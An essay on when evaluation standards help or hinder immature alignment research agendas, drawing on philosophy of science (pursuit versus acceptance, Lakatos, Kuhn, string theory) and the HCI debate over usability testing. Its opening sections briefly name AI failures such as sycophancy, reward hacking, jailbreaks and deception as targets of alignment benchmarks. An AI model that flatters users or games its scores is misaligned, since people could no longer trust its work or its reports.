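# When early evaluation standards help or hurt new alignment research

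## What an evaluation standard does to a young research agenda

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. These are mostly large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and then from feedback. Developers don't write out a model's behaviour line by line, and they can't simply look up what it will do in a new situation. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), judged most current models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Much alignment research is aimed at those future systems, which makes its results hard to judge, but the people who do, publish and fund the work still have to judge them.

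In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks (2025) compared this situation with the rest of machine learning. People who design model architectures want lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Those who make systems run efficiently want higher throughput, and those who work on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, want higher average reward in standard environments. These researchers know which number they want to move and can tell whether last month's work moved it, but alignment researchers mostly cannot.

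Marks illustrates the trouble with an invented conversation. Alice, an alignment researcher, wants AI systems to behave robustly as their developers intend. Bob keeps asking whether she means something more concrete, such as stopping jailbreaks (where a user tricks a model into breaking its rules), training models to be helpful and harmless, or finding and fixing sycophancy (flattering the user) and reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task). Alice half accepts each suggestion and then backs away from it. She sees sycophancy and reward hacking as test cases for a general solution. If a method fixed only one of them, she would need to know how it worked to tell whether it was real progress.

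According to Marks, this vagueness causes several problems. Junior researchers do not know what to work on. People argue about which research bets are succeeding, but nobody can settle the question, so a small group of senior figures who disagree among themselves ends up steering the field. An individual project gets about one bit of feedback, from how well people receive the finished paper.

The subject itself is part of the cause. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nobody can safely test whether an advanced AI would do serious harm by giving it the chance. So researchers use proxy tasks, which they can score today and which they hope will track a goal they cannot yet measure. Honesty tests and experiments on weaker, safer models are both proxy tasks. Someone then has to judge how far the results apply to the advanced AI.

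Things have improved somewhat since Marks wrote in August 2025. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy, that public tests can already score. It distinguishes these from harder problems such as scalable oversight, the supervision of AI on work that people struggle to check. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) adds that it is also hard to score whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing, and explains where each falls short. The company also says it cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it.

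That position is reasonable for a company with a model to release. It is harder to apply to a research agenda, meaning a line of work with a shared goal, assumptions and methods. An agenda is immature when its methods are undeveloped and its researchers do not yet agree on what would count as success. Marks's complaint now applies less to the known failures of present models and more to immature agendas.

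### Measure, bar and consequence

An evaluation standard consists of a measure, a threshold on that measure, and a consequence for falling short. In machine learning, the measure is usually a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed task with shared data and a scoring rule, used to compare methods. The threshold is often the score of a baseline, the simple or established method that a new method must beat.

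The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how the parts fit together. They had AI agents invent training methods to reduce each failure, and scored every method by the share of the remaining room for improvement that it closed:

headroom closed = (method's score − baseline score) / (perfect score − baseline score)

If the baseline score is 60 out of 100 and a method reaches 80, it has closed half the headroom. To set a human baseline, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the best of the AI agents' methods beat theirs. The share of headroom closed is a measure, and the human baseline is a bar. The bar would become a standard if a conference rejected every method that fell below it.

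How a score will be used deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a measure good enough to guide a researcher's next experiment can be nowhere near good enough for a funding decision. Suppose a new tool for finding hidden flaws in models raises the detection rate from 50% to 52%. A researcher who sees that result can try another version the next day. If the measure is a bit off, the researcher loses a day, and even a disappointing score may be the most useful result of the week. But if a reviewer rejects the paper because the gain is only two points, other researchers may never hear of the tool, and its inventor learns what reviewers like and picks the next project accordingly. If a funder ends the grant, the team breaks up and stops producing evidence about the idea.

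Voluntary guidance can also become enforceable later. Nora Ammann wrote a series of posts on what counts as evidence in alignment research and how to measure progress in it, and deliberately stopped short of setting formal norms. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes turning her insights into enforceable norms, including preregistration, which requires researchers to commit to their hypotheses and analysis before they see the data. Preregistration may well be good advice for almost everybody, but whether to enforce it on researchers who are still working out their hypothesis seems to me a separate question.

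### Dropping too much and keeping too much

A standard can lead to two kinds of error: false rejection, which means dropping an agenda that would have succeeded with more work, and false retention, which means continuing an agenda that a fair test would have ended.

The forum post *The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a concern about false rejection. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, which takes more resources than black-box methods that look only at inputs and outputs. The post argues that because interpretability work must still beat black-box baselines, the work that survives is whatever beats them, whether or not it produced understanding. This mechanism is plausible, but to show that it has caused a false rejection, someone would have to name a line of work that was abandoned for this reason and would otherwise have succeeded.

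Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the opposite error with nineteenth-century physics. Physicists widely accepted, on little evidence, a luminiferous aether that supposedly carried light waves. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

If the measure stays the same, a higher bar means fewer false retentions and more false rejections. Where to set it depends on the probability and harm of each error, which one can at least write down. A better measure can reduce both errors at once, which is why so much of the argument is about measures. False rejections are also harder to notice. A bad agenda that continues leaves a record of papers and salaries, and perhaps eventually a visible failure. When a good agenda stops, nobody does the work that would have exposed the mistake, so any tally of past errors probably undercounts false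 rejections.

Both errors can still happen without standards. Someone must decide what to work on and what to fund, and Bowkis and colleagues count that decision among the tasks where criteria are unclear and human judgement is systematically flawed.

### The wrong test, and the right test too soon

A standard is premature if people enforce it before they know that its measure tracks the goal, or before a sound idea could pass it. A landlord who picks plumbers by how fast they answer the phone makes the first mistake, and the test will still be wrong in ten years. A gardener who digs up an apple tree because it bore no fruit in its first autumn makes the second, by applying the right test several years too early.

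When a young research agenda scores low on an evaluation, it can be hard to tell whether more time would help, because agendas that need time and agendas that time won't help both produce low scores.

Whether a test is the wrong one depends on its construct validity, which is how well it measures what people say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains a construct as a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, the way one measures height. The classic check, which goes back to Cronbach and Meehl in 1955, is to compare scores from several tests. Scores should agree across tests of the same construct and agree less with tests of other things. A young agenda usually has at most one test, so its researchers often cannot run this check.

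Many established benchmarks also lack evidence that they measure what they are meant to. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They break a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers counted fairly modest evidence, such as an argument that the design better captured what users want. Most articles defined their phenomenon, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks, with targets like "harmlessness", often fell into this group.

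A valid measure also tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimise for the measure. This is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who expressed the idea in a 1975 article on monetary policy. For example, a call centre that pays staff per completed call will get many short calls, even if the number of calls was once a decent guide to who worked hard.

A metric that can be gamed does much more harm in some fields than in others. Marks notes that perplexity could probably be gamed, but that in practice researchers who train large models don't bother. They trust the metric enough to treat lowering it as the goal. Alignment researchers have less reason to trust their metrics, because they often cannot tell a method that games a proxy from one that makes a model safer. Marks, who proposes a metric for one branch of the field in the same essay, agrees that a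 bad metric is worse than none. Designing benchmarks and metrics is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research, according to Cotton-Barratt (2026) in *Three types of automated alignment work*.

### Is alignment "preparadigmatic"?

People in the field often explain the lack of agreed measures by calling alignment preparadigmatic, a term from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn first uses "paradigm" to mean a scientific achievement impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. Researchers who share a paradigm also share standards for good work.

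Before that happens, a field has competing schools. Kuhn's example is the study of light before Newton. One school thought that light consisted of particles coming off objects, another that it was a change in the medium between object and eye, and a third that the eye gave something off. Each school stressed the observations that its theory explained best, and the schools did not all have to use the same methods or explain the same phenomena. A test that one school designed would have been a poor way to judge the others.

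Alignment is in a similar position. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a wiki entry from the research group Dovetail, describes a field that lacks generally agreed concepts, theories or methods but agrees on a cluster of problems. Alignment may not have even that much agreement. According to *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), the word "alignment" covers three separate aims, labeled Task Reliability, Social Judiciousness and Takeover Avoidance. Researchers who pursue the last two mostly cite others who share their aim. By the paper's own account, this shows that the communities are fairly insular, but not whether their aims conflict.

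Because the field has no shared frames, tools or strategy yet, the alignment researcher John Wentworth has advised researchers to spend a lot of effort explaining their own. *Disagreements about alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly recommends stating the assumptions behind each framework, attacking them, and holding conferences on foundations.

Thomas Kwa objects that this misreads Kuhn. On his reading, a paradigm wins by solving problems that people outside the school already recognise as important, not by people explaining their views to each other until they settle on an average. He therefore suggests that researchers find out which problems other camps care about and use their own methods to work on them. He names five people whose clusters of researchers could serve as judges, including the theorist Nate Soares and the interpretability researcher David Bau.

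Kuhn's text supports Kwa on the main point. It also supports a fairly lenient standard, since a new paradigm has to look better than its competitors but never explains all the facts. Benjamin Franklin's theory of electricity won over the field largely because it explained the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, but it still could not fully explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

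The label "pre-paradigmatic" may matter less than its users suppose. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network computes internally, has had a paradigm all along because it inherited nearly all its concepts and methods from neuroscience. Sharkey grants that someone who sees it as a branch of machine learning could fairly conclude the opposite. Kuhn himself revised the idea in a 1969 postscript, where he wrote that even the early schools have paradigms of a sort, and that what changes as a field matures is that its paradigm begins to supply puzzles along with clues to their solution.

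Kwa's advice is a good test of whether an approach deserves wide adoption, but it is less helpful for an agenda that has not solved anything yet. People who believed electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, and their attempts produced the Leyden jar. At the time, their theory poorly explained many known cases of attraction and repulsion. A reviewer who required it to explain those cases would have had reasonable grounds to stop their work before anyone built the jar.

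## Judging whether an untested idea is worth pursuing

The experimenters who tried to bottle electricity only had to think the idea that it was a fluid was worth trying, even if they did not believe it. In 1977 the philosopher Larry Laudan drew this distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it "as if it were true". Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, gives the example of researchers deciding whether they can safely give a drug to a volunteer in a trial. Pursuing a theory means working on it to see what it yields.

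Laudan noticed that scientists often work on theories that are "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals". A new theory starts with fewer successes than the established one, and it gains more only if somebody works on it before it deserves acceptance. If scientists considered only whether a theory deserved acceptance, they would have no good reason to develop a new one.

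Believing an idea and pursuing it also follow different rules, as Cabrera shows in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit*. People can choose to write a grant proposal about an idea, but they mostly cannot choose to believe it. It is sensible to test ten mutually exclusive hypotheses but irrational to believe them all. Physicists work on both general relativity and quantum mechanics, although the two theories contradict each other in their present forms. A researcher can even pursue an idea that is still too vague to be true or false.

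So thin evidence is not by itself a reason to drop an idea or to work on it. Philosophers have proposed several criteria for deciding which unproven ideas are worth pursuing.

### Signs of promise

Laudan judges whether a research tradition is worth pursuing by how fast it solves problems. Suppose an old theory has solved a hundred problems and now solves two a year, while a new one has solved ten and solves five a year. If the problems are equally important, Laudan would have scientists accept the old theory and pursue the new one. Applying this rule requires a record of when each problem was solved and how much it matters.

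An idea proposed last month has no record of progress to judge. Even for older ideas, the record partly reflects how many people were working on them. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, give the example of general relativity, which physicists worked on intensively for about a decade after 1915. The field then stagnated outside the mainstream from the mid-1920s to the mid-1950s, before a major revival. Anyone who judged it in 1940 by its rate of progress would have given up on it.

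This is a counterexample only if a high rate of progress is necessary for pursuit. Under Laudan's rule, it is always rational to pursue the tradition with the highest rate, which leaves open what to do about a slow one. But people most need advice about slow traditions. Slow progress can also drive researchers out of a field, which slows it further.

Laurie Anne Whitt looked for signs of promise that depend less on speed. The criteria in *Indices of Theory Promise* (Whitt 1992) include empirical fertility, roughly how much new empirical work a theory opens up, and conceptual viability, roughly whether its concepts are in good enough shape to support that work. An evaluator would look at what the theory gives researchers to do next, such as an analogy that points to particular problems or a strategy for experiments. *Conceptual dimensions of theory appraisal* (Whitt 1988) also describes how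 a theory's concepts can improve, for instance when researchers sharpen them or borrow from theories in other domains.

Fertility is ambiguous, though. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, reports Ernan McMullin's distinction between proven fertility, which a theory has already shown, and untested fertility, which people merely expect of it. A young idea has only untested fertility, which is what the evaluator is trying to estimate. Fischer adds that Whitt does not spell out what makes an experimental strategy good. Conceptual viability is easier to check early, but a strict check would have ruled out some excellent physics, such as Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, in which electrons circled the nucleus without losing energy, something classical physics did not allow.

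Šešelja and Straßer (2014), in *Epistemic justification in the context of pursuit*, start from Laurence BonJour's theory that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. They judge a young theory by its potential coherence, that is, whether it could become consistent, richly connected by inferences, and good at explaining. They also require the theory to have a programmatic character, meaning some plan for developing it. The evaluator in Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer's *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* focuses on this plan rather than on facts the theory cannot yet explain, a standard that would have favored the fluid theory of electricity.

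They want such theories available because science may hit a crisis and need to replace an accepted theory. Virmajoki (2023), in *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures*, points out that if no crisis comes, the effort spent on backups is wasted. He argues that every criterion of this sort assumes something about where science might go and that its defenders should state that assumption, but he does not reject the criterion.

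A more direct problem is that some ideas are worth pursuing even though they could never become acceptable. Duerr and Fischer mention the Ising model of magnetism and Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods segregate. Both deliberately and grossly simplify what they describe, but people learn a lot from them. The standard also depends heavily on the word "potential", and almost any vague idea might become coherent if enough clever people worked on it for long enough. We would at least want to know how likely that is and how much work it would take.

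### Weighing gain against cost

Charles Sanders Peirce made this point more than a century ago: hypotheses are plentiful, and testing them costs time, energy and money. One can write the basic calculation as

expected gain = value of the result × probability of getting it

and then compare the expected gain with the cost. Suppose a long shot has a 5% chance of a result worth 100 units, and a safe project has an 80% chance of a result worth 5. Their expected gains are 5 and 4, so at equal cost the long shot is the better choice. If the long shot costs 3 units and the safe project costs 1, the safe project wins.

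Sometimes a test is valuable whichever way it comes out, though this is rare for new ideas. Physicists argued for years that they would learn a great deal from experiments at the Large Hadron Collider whether they found the Higgs boson or ruled it out.

In Duerr and Fischer's "virtue-economic" account, an evaluator estimates the gain from an untested idea by the prospect that it will turn out to have virtues such as accuracy, explanatory power, coherence with other knowledge, and the ability to unify separate phenomena. The evaluator weighs this gain against the mental effort of pursuing the idea, which is less if the idea is simple or familiar, comes with a plan, or resembles an area where researchers already have the tools. Duerr and Fischer don't expect anyone to put real numbers on the gain or the effort. They say the evaluator should be an expert and as impartial as possible.

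The evaluator also has to decide how much weight to give each virtue. Duerr and Fischer suggest that evaluators check these weights against the scientific achievements they admire and their general views about science, then adjust all three until they fit together. For example, a physicist who valued familiarity above every other virtue would struggle to explain why special relativity was so good, and would have to change either that weighting or their opinion of the theory.

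This account is more complete than the others because it includes cost, but an evaluator can still go wrong in several ways. Virtues such as simplicity are ambiguous. Copernicus's model explained the general motions of the planets more simply than the Earth-centred one, but was no simpler to use for numerical predictions. Two competent people can also weigh the same virtues differently, and Duerr and Fischer accept that both may be rational.

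I worry more about the calibration, because Duerr and Fischer's examples of admired achievements (Bohr's atom, the modern synthesis in evolutionary biology, and relativity) are all successes. To find out whether simplicity or unifying power predicts success, we would also need to know how many failed ideas had these qualities, and hardly anyone keeps track of failures.

The account can at least contradict accepted opinion. Duerr and Fischer cite J. Brian Pitts's argument that, if simplicity and conservatism are given moderate weight, a rival to general relativity was more worth pursuing until the late 1910s. They count this as a strength. The judgement may well have been right on the evidence of the time, but it would still have been a mistake for every physicist to act on it.

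In *Pursuitworthy Experiments*, Fischer (2026) has since extended the approach to experiments, using virtues such as precision and a clear signal. These are probably easier to estimate in advance than a theory's future explanatory power.

### How long to wait

None of these criteria includes a time limit, and an idea can still be no more than promising after fifteen years. Imre Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend argued over what to do about this in Lakatos and Musgrave's 1970 collection, *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*.

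Lakatos thought scientists should judge research programmes rather than single theories. A programme has a hard core of assumptions, which its researchers protect while they change everything else. It is progressive as long as new versions predict new facts and some of the predictions succeed, and degenerating when researchers only patch it to fit facts that others have found. Lakatos called it "dangerous methodological cruelty" to treat a programme's first version as something to refute, because that version may describe only idealised cases, and the programme may take decades to produce its first new prediction.

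Bohr's atom was one of his main examples. The 1913 model had a single electron circling a fixed nucleus, and it predicted which wavelengths of light hydrogen emits. One series of lines did not fit. Edward Pickering had found it in the light of a star, and Alfred Fowler had produced it in a tube of hydrogen and helium and attributed it to the hydrogen. Bohr replied that the lines came from ionised helium, and correctly predicted that they would also appear in a tube of helium and chlorine. Fowler then objected that the measured wavelengths still differed from Bohr's values. Bohr answered that the nucleus is not fixed, because it and the electron both orbit their common centre of gravity. Fowler conceded the point once Bohr had corrected for this. A strict reviewer could have declared the model refuted after either mismatch.

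Other programmes need much longer. The kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of atoms, for decades trailed a rival theory that did not involve atoms. It overtook the rival only in 1905, when it explained Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid.

Lakatos thought a young programme should be sheltered from a powerful rival only "for a while", and provided it would count as progress if the rival did not exist. He held that scientists have an objective reason to drop a programme when a rival explains everything it explained and predicts more. Bohr's programme ended this way. By the early 1920s its supporters were changing formulas just to fit the data, and wave mechanics soon replaced it.

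Feyerabend objected that "for a while" has no practical force without a time limit. A programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to enter a long period of advance. If Lakatos sets no limit, his standard never requires anyone to stop. If he sets one, the programme's supporters can ask why they should not wait a little longer. Feyerabend concluded that Lakatos's standards were a "verbal ornament".

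He was largely right about this. Lakatos does forbid some ways of defending a programme, such as explaining away a failed experiment with an assumption invented for the purpose. But Lakatos also allows that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it, so it is hard to see what a rule about when to quit could forbid.

However, Feyerabend's argument is against a general rule for when waiting becomes irrational, and people deciding what to work on next year don't need one. They need to know whether another year on this programme is likely to be worth more than a year on something else. The reason not to wait a little longer is that waiting keeps researchers from other work. How strong that reason is depends on what the other work is, so it has to be weighed separately for each programme and doesn't set a universal deadline.

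Penn and Bauer (2025), in *Judging the Worth of Pursuing*, go further and replace the single verdict with an ongoing assessment of how a project responds to new experiments, to models that other people are developing, and to changes in how people use its results. They compare, for example, Ptolemaic astronomy with pseudoscientific geocentrism. Both put the Earth at the centre, so that claim can't distinguish them. They judge a project's viability by its response to stable practices, and its promise by its response to practices that researchers expect to become stable. Support then rises and falls as the project changes, following what they call "dynamic trajectories". They want philosophers who work inside scientific projects to make these assessments, because they require knowledge of both the science and its history.

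This makes Feyerabend's question somewhat less troubling. If cutting a programme is a mistake, a funder who reduces it from ten researchers to six and reviews it again in two years has made a smaller mistake than one who closes it. But the funder still needs a reason for each cut, and a series of small cuts can end a programme without anyone having decided to end it. Responsiveness can also be a misleading measure. Bohr's followers were very responsive to the data when they were patching their formulas, but by then the programme was running out of ideas.

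### String theory

String theory is a good test of whether the distinction between pursuit and acceptance helps in a real dispute. According to the theory, the smallest constituents of matter are tiny vibrating strings, and different vibrations appear to us as different particles. It began as a theory of the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, but it failed. In 1974 physicists found that it might instead unify gravity with the other three fundamental forces, which the standard theory of particles cannot do.

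According to Cabrera, supporters and critics of string theory largely agree on the facts. A direct test would take energies several orders of magnitude higher than any existing particle accelerator can reach. The theory also has around 10^500 possible solutions, and nobody knows which one, if any, describes our universe. Yet for many years string theorists formed one of the largest groups in theoretical physics and wrote most of its top-cited papers.

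The physicists Lee Smolin and Peter Woit have explained this popularity by groupthink and career incentives. The philosopher Richard Dawid thinks that string theorists have moved, without quite intending to, to a new way of assessing theories without direct tests. He identifies three arguments that they rely on:

- Nobody has found another way to unify the forces.
- The theory turned out to explain things that it was not designed to explain. For instance, it implies the existence of the graviton, the hypothetical particle that carries gravity.
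- Similar theories in particle physics have succeeded before.

Cabrera thinks that both sides of the string theory debate confuse whether a theory is worth pursuing with whether it should be accepted. Woit, for example, expressed surprise that leading theorists chose to believe string theory must be true instead of giving it up for its lack of predictions. But theorists can also work on a theory without believing it, and one that makes no predictions may still deserve that work. Dawid writes that physicists "trust" string theory and find it "viable", which could mean that they believe it or that they think it worth developing.

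This ambiguity is a problem for Dawid's thesis. If he means acceptance, he attributes to string theorists a confidence that most of them would, on reflection, deny having. If he means pursuit, there has been no revolution, because scientists never agreed on rules for pursuit that could be overthrown. Cabrera suggests treating Dawid's three arguments as reasons to pursue the theory. For example, the lack of alternatives is weak evidence that string theory is true, but it is a fairly good reason to keep working on it if the goal is to unify the forces.

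I find this more convincing as an account of the arguments than of the people in the debate. As Cabrera acknowledges in a footnote, Dawid said at a 2015 workshop in Munich that he meant his arguments as reasons to believe. He may have been mistaken, but he was not confusing belief with pursuit. Smolin granted that string theory was worth studying, even though he compared it to intelligent design. His main complaint was that it got too much attention and its alternatives too little.

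So even if the confusion were cleared up, there would still be a real disagreement about how many physicists should work on string theory. The argument from missing alternatives does not settle it, since they may be missing partly because so few people were looking for them. Cabrera does not try to settle it either, and offers no general theory of when to pursue an idea.

### What the criteria rule out

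The criteria do exclude some projects. Duerr and Fischer would not pursue an idea that has costs and no prospect of teaching us anything, even if no other project were competing for the money. Between two projects that promise the same gain, they choose the cheaper one. Cabrera also excludes ideas that are impossible to work on in practice, such as a theory whose equations would take ten million years to write down, and ideas that are almost certainly true but uninformative, such as the explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to cause sleep.

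DiMarco and Khalifa (2022) argue in *Sins of inquiry* that a line of research deserves criticism when researchers break the norms for asking and answering questions. Duerr and Fischer object that this is little help in the usual case, where every project has some faults and several compete for the same money.

Under these criteria, critics cannot dismiss an idea as not worth pursuing merely because it is unproven, though supporters still need more than its promise to show that it is true.

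Most decisions fall between these cases, so the evaluator has to estimate how likely the idea is to succeed, how much success would matter, and what else the researchers could do. People with the same evidence will often disagree about these estimates. Lichtenstein argues, from cases in astronomy, geology and biology, that scientists who seem to be disputing which theory is best now are often disagreeing about which will be best later, or about which questions matter most. More data on how the theories currently perform may not resolve these disagreements.

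The best choice also depends on whether one is selecting a single project or a set. Šešelja and colleagues describe two top candidates, neither clearly more promising than the other. One would use up the whole budget, while the other would leave enough for a third, somewhat less promising project. The pair may be the better choice. The philosopher Hasok Chang, who defends pursuing several approaches at once, compares this to deciding how many places to set at a table, and says it doesn't settle whom to invite. Duerr and Fischer offer their account as a way to choose which ideas to pursue, either by accepting every idea above some threshold or by ranking them. They leave the threshold to the evaluator.

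## How early testing can reject good ideas in interface design

In human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them, reviewers of conference papers have much of the power to decide which ideas are worth pursuing. By the 2000s, they expected anyone who proposed a new interface to test it on users, preferably in a controlled experiment.

Greenberg and Buxton criticised this expectation in *Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)*, presented in 2008 at CHI, the field's best-known conference. They used "usability evaluation" to mean watching people use a system in a laboratory, running controlled experiments on it, or inspecting it for faults. Both men had practised and recommended such evaluation for decades and wanted the field to keep using it in most cases, but they objected to requiring it everywhere.

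In its guide, CHI told authors with a new design that they would probably want to run tests demonstrating its effectiveness, and warned that reviewers often reject papers over validity rather than contribution. According to Barkhuus and Rode's analysis of 24 years of CHI papers, cited by Greenberg and Buxton, almost all accepted papers had come to include some evaluation. In the more recent papers, about 70% of evaluations were quantitative and about 25% were qualitative. These figures suggest that skipping evaluation was risky, but they cover only accepted papers, so they cannot show how many good designs reviewers rejected for lack of a test. Greenberg and Buxton often heard colleagues say that a paper without a quantitative study had little chance, and they believed that people had begun to choose the method first and then look for a question to fit it.

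### How a test can sink a promising design

Suppose a team builds a rough program for sorting photographs on a table-sized touch screen. Greenberg and Buxton would call it a sketch. A sketch can be a drawing, a video or a working program, and it conveys the main idea but leaves much of the detail crude or missing. A prototype, in their terms, approximates the finished product and helps people evaluate the idea. The team wouldn't run a controlled experiment on a drawing, but it tests the touch-screen program as if it were a prototype, because the program runs and so looks more finished than it is.

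The test is then likely to find more problems than benefits, because most usability methods look for problems. An observer can count how often the screen misses a touch, but cannot easily measure how a family would benefit from the table after owning it for a year. Greenberg and Buxton think that a meaningful evaluation has to weigh drawbacks against benefits, and that these methods mostly measure the drawbacks.

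The table looks worse still if the team compares it with a mouse and folders, which have had decades of refinement. It may be slower only because nobody has had time to improve it, but the team may drop it, or a reviewer may reject it, for being slower.

If the team carries on instead, it fixes the missed touches on its list of faults, tests again and fixes whatever turns up. This improves the first idea, but it takes time the team could have spent sketching five others, one of which might be much better. Greenberg and Buxton call this getting the design right, as opposed to getting the right design. They compare it to hill climbing, a search method that always steps upwards and so may end on a small hill beside a mountain.

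So early testing can lead the team to reject the table, or it can keep them attached to the table instead of exploring ideas that nobody sketched. More patience would help with the first problem but could easily make the second worse.

Testing later also doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. Greenberg and Buxton borrow a distinction from Thomas Landauer between systems that are too hard to use and systems that do too little that is useful. Usability tests mostly detect the first problem. Many early airline reservation websites were abysmal to use, but people used them heavily anyway. If the goal is usefulness, a test of ease of use is partly the wrong test for a finished product as well as for a sketch. This problem is distinct from testing too soon, though Greenberg and Buxton do not always separate the two. Even with better hardware, a usability test would not show whether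 anybody wants a photo table.

### Tests that are too easy to pass

Greenberg and Buxton also think that the required tests promote poor ideas. A researcher who wants to show that a new technique beats an old one usually chooses the tasks and the old technique, and often sets up a situation that favours the new technique without realising it. Greenberg and Buxton call the result an existence proof, since it shows that the new technique does better in at least one case, and they remark that it would be surprising if a researcher could not find one. In a risky test, the researcher would try hard to find cases where the new technique does worse.

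A new technique can also look better by chance. Suppose it is no better than the old one, and a researcher tries both on ten unrelated tasks, with a 5% chance of a false win for the new technique on each. The chance of at least one false win is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

The complaint that the test rejects good ideas seems to conflict with the first complaint, that almost any technique can pass. Probably some ideas fit the standard experiment much better than others. Two kinds of menu have the same users and tasks, and a half-second difference between them is easy to detect. A touch table may have no obvious rival and no agreed tasks. Small improvements can therefore meet the requirement more easily than large departures. Greenberg and Buxton saw something similar as members and chairs of conference committees. Reviewers accepted papers on slight performance differences between menus, but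 they tended to dismiss a new study of a large touch surface as something that "has been done before", because they knew too little about the area to see how it differed from the last one.

An existence proof is a reasonable ground for pursuing a technique but a weak one for accepting it. Greenberg and Buxton make a similar distinction, recommending existence proofs for really novel inventions and risky tests for modest variations on established ones. However, the harder tests seldom came later. Other researchers could have replicated the first study under less favourable conditions, but CHI reviewers rarely regarded replications as a strong result, so a technique could enter the literature after a favourable test and never undergo a harder one.

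The habit seems to have lasted. A 2026 working note, *prototyping to understand humans*, describes a common routine in which researchers build a tool, compare it with a baseline, show that users do better with it or like it more, and claim a contribution.

### Inventions that nobody tested

Greenberg and Buxton use Ivan Sutherland's Sketchpad, from 1963, as an example of what the field might lose. Users of this graphics editor drew with a light pen while working an array of buttons, switches and knobs. It became perhaps the most influential system in computer graphics. Nobody evaluated it, and Greenberg and Buxton think it would probably have done badly if someone had, because its controls were complicated and its display was poor.

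Douglas Engelbart demonstrated his NLS system in 1968, and it shaped graphical interfaces, hypertext and software for group work. He designed it for highly trained office workers. In 1945, Vannevar Bush proposed the Memex, a machine that would link records on microfilm. He never built it, but it inspired hypertext and the World Wide Web. Bush was thinking of knowledge workers and did not foresee online shopping or social networks. If either man had run usability tests, he would have tested his design on users and tasks that turned out not to be the important ones.

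These cases show that an untested system can be very influential. They are much weaker evidence that testing leads people to reject good ideas, because Greenberg and Buxton, like Duerr and Fischer, picked only successes. A usability test might have saved the makers of failed systems years of work. The example of neural networks, which people also often cite as an idea tested too soon, has the same selection problem. No test stopped Sketchpad, NLS or the Memex, so the claim that one would have is a guess, though a plausible one for Sketchpad.

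*Interface Systems Evaluation & Innovation*, a 2010 blog post by a research scientist, offers better evidence, a case where reviewers applied the standard and got it wrong. The Hypertext conference rejected the first papers on the World Wide Web, which was already a working system, because they did not show a clear improvement over existing systems such as Microcosm. As a forecast of the Web's importance, the decision was badly wrong. But it was not a false rejection in the full sense, because nobody dropped the Web. People could put up websites without the conference's approval. An idea that needs a grant or an expensive laboratory may be dropped if reviewers reject it.

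Greenberg and Buxton's example of radio supports testing more than they seem to intend. In 1901 Guglielmo Marconi tried to send the letter "s" across the Atlantic in Morse code. He used balloons to raise the antenna, and he and his assistant heard three faint clicks. This setup would have failed a usability test, and it gave no evidence about broadcasting, which Marconi did not foresee. But many scientists suspected that the clicks were atmospheric noise. They were asking whether the signal had arrived at all, which is a fair question about a new invention. A new technology can be exempt from usability tests and still have to show that it does the basic thing its inventor claims.

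The 2007 version of *Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)* warned in its abstract that evaluation during brainstorming can "kill" creative ideas. The published abstract softened this to say that early testing can "mute" them. The historical examples support "mute" better, since none of them is about an idea that died.

### The case for insisting on tests

Henry Lieberman of MIT had made this argument five years earlier, in a 2003 essay called "The Tyranny of Evaluation" that he presented at a fringe session of CHI. Kristensson (2010), in *Tyranny of evaluation*, summarises the essay as an attack on the tendency to reject papers on groundbreaking systems solely because they lacked empirical evidence. Lieberman compared user studies with Galileo dropping balls from the Tower of Pisa and added: "Trouble is, people aren't balls." Presumably he meant that people vary more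 than falling balls do, so one person's experience with an interface is a weaker guide to the next person's.

In the title of his reply, Shumin Zhai, who worked on input devices at IBM, adapted Churchill's remark about democracy to say that evaluation was the worst form of research in the field except for all the others. Zhai conceded that controlled experiments can be burdensome and limited, but he worried that without them the field would become a "faith-based" enterprise, in which people accepted what inventors and designers said about their own work. *Make Evaluation Poverty History* (Cockton, 2007) quotes from both essays.

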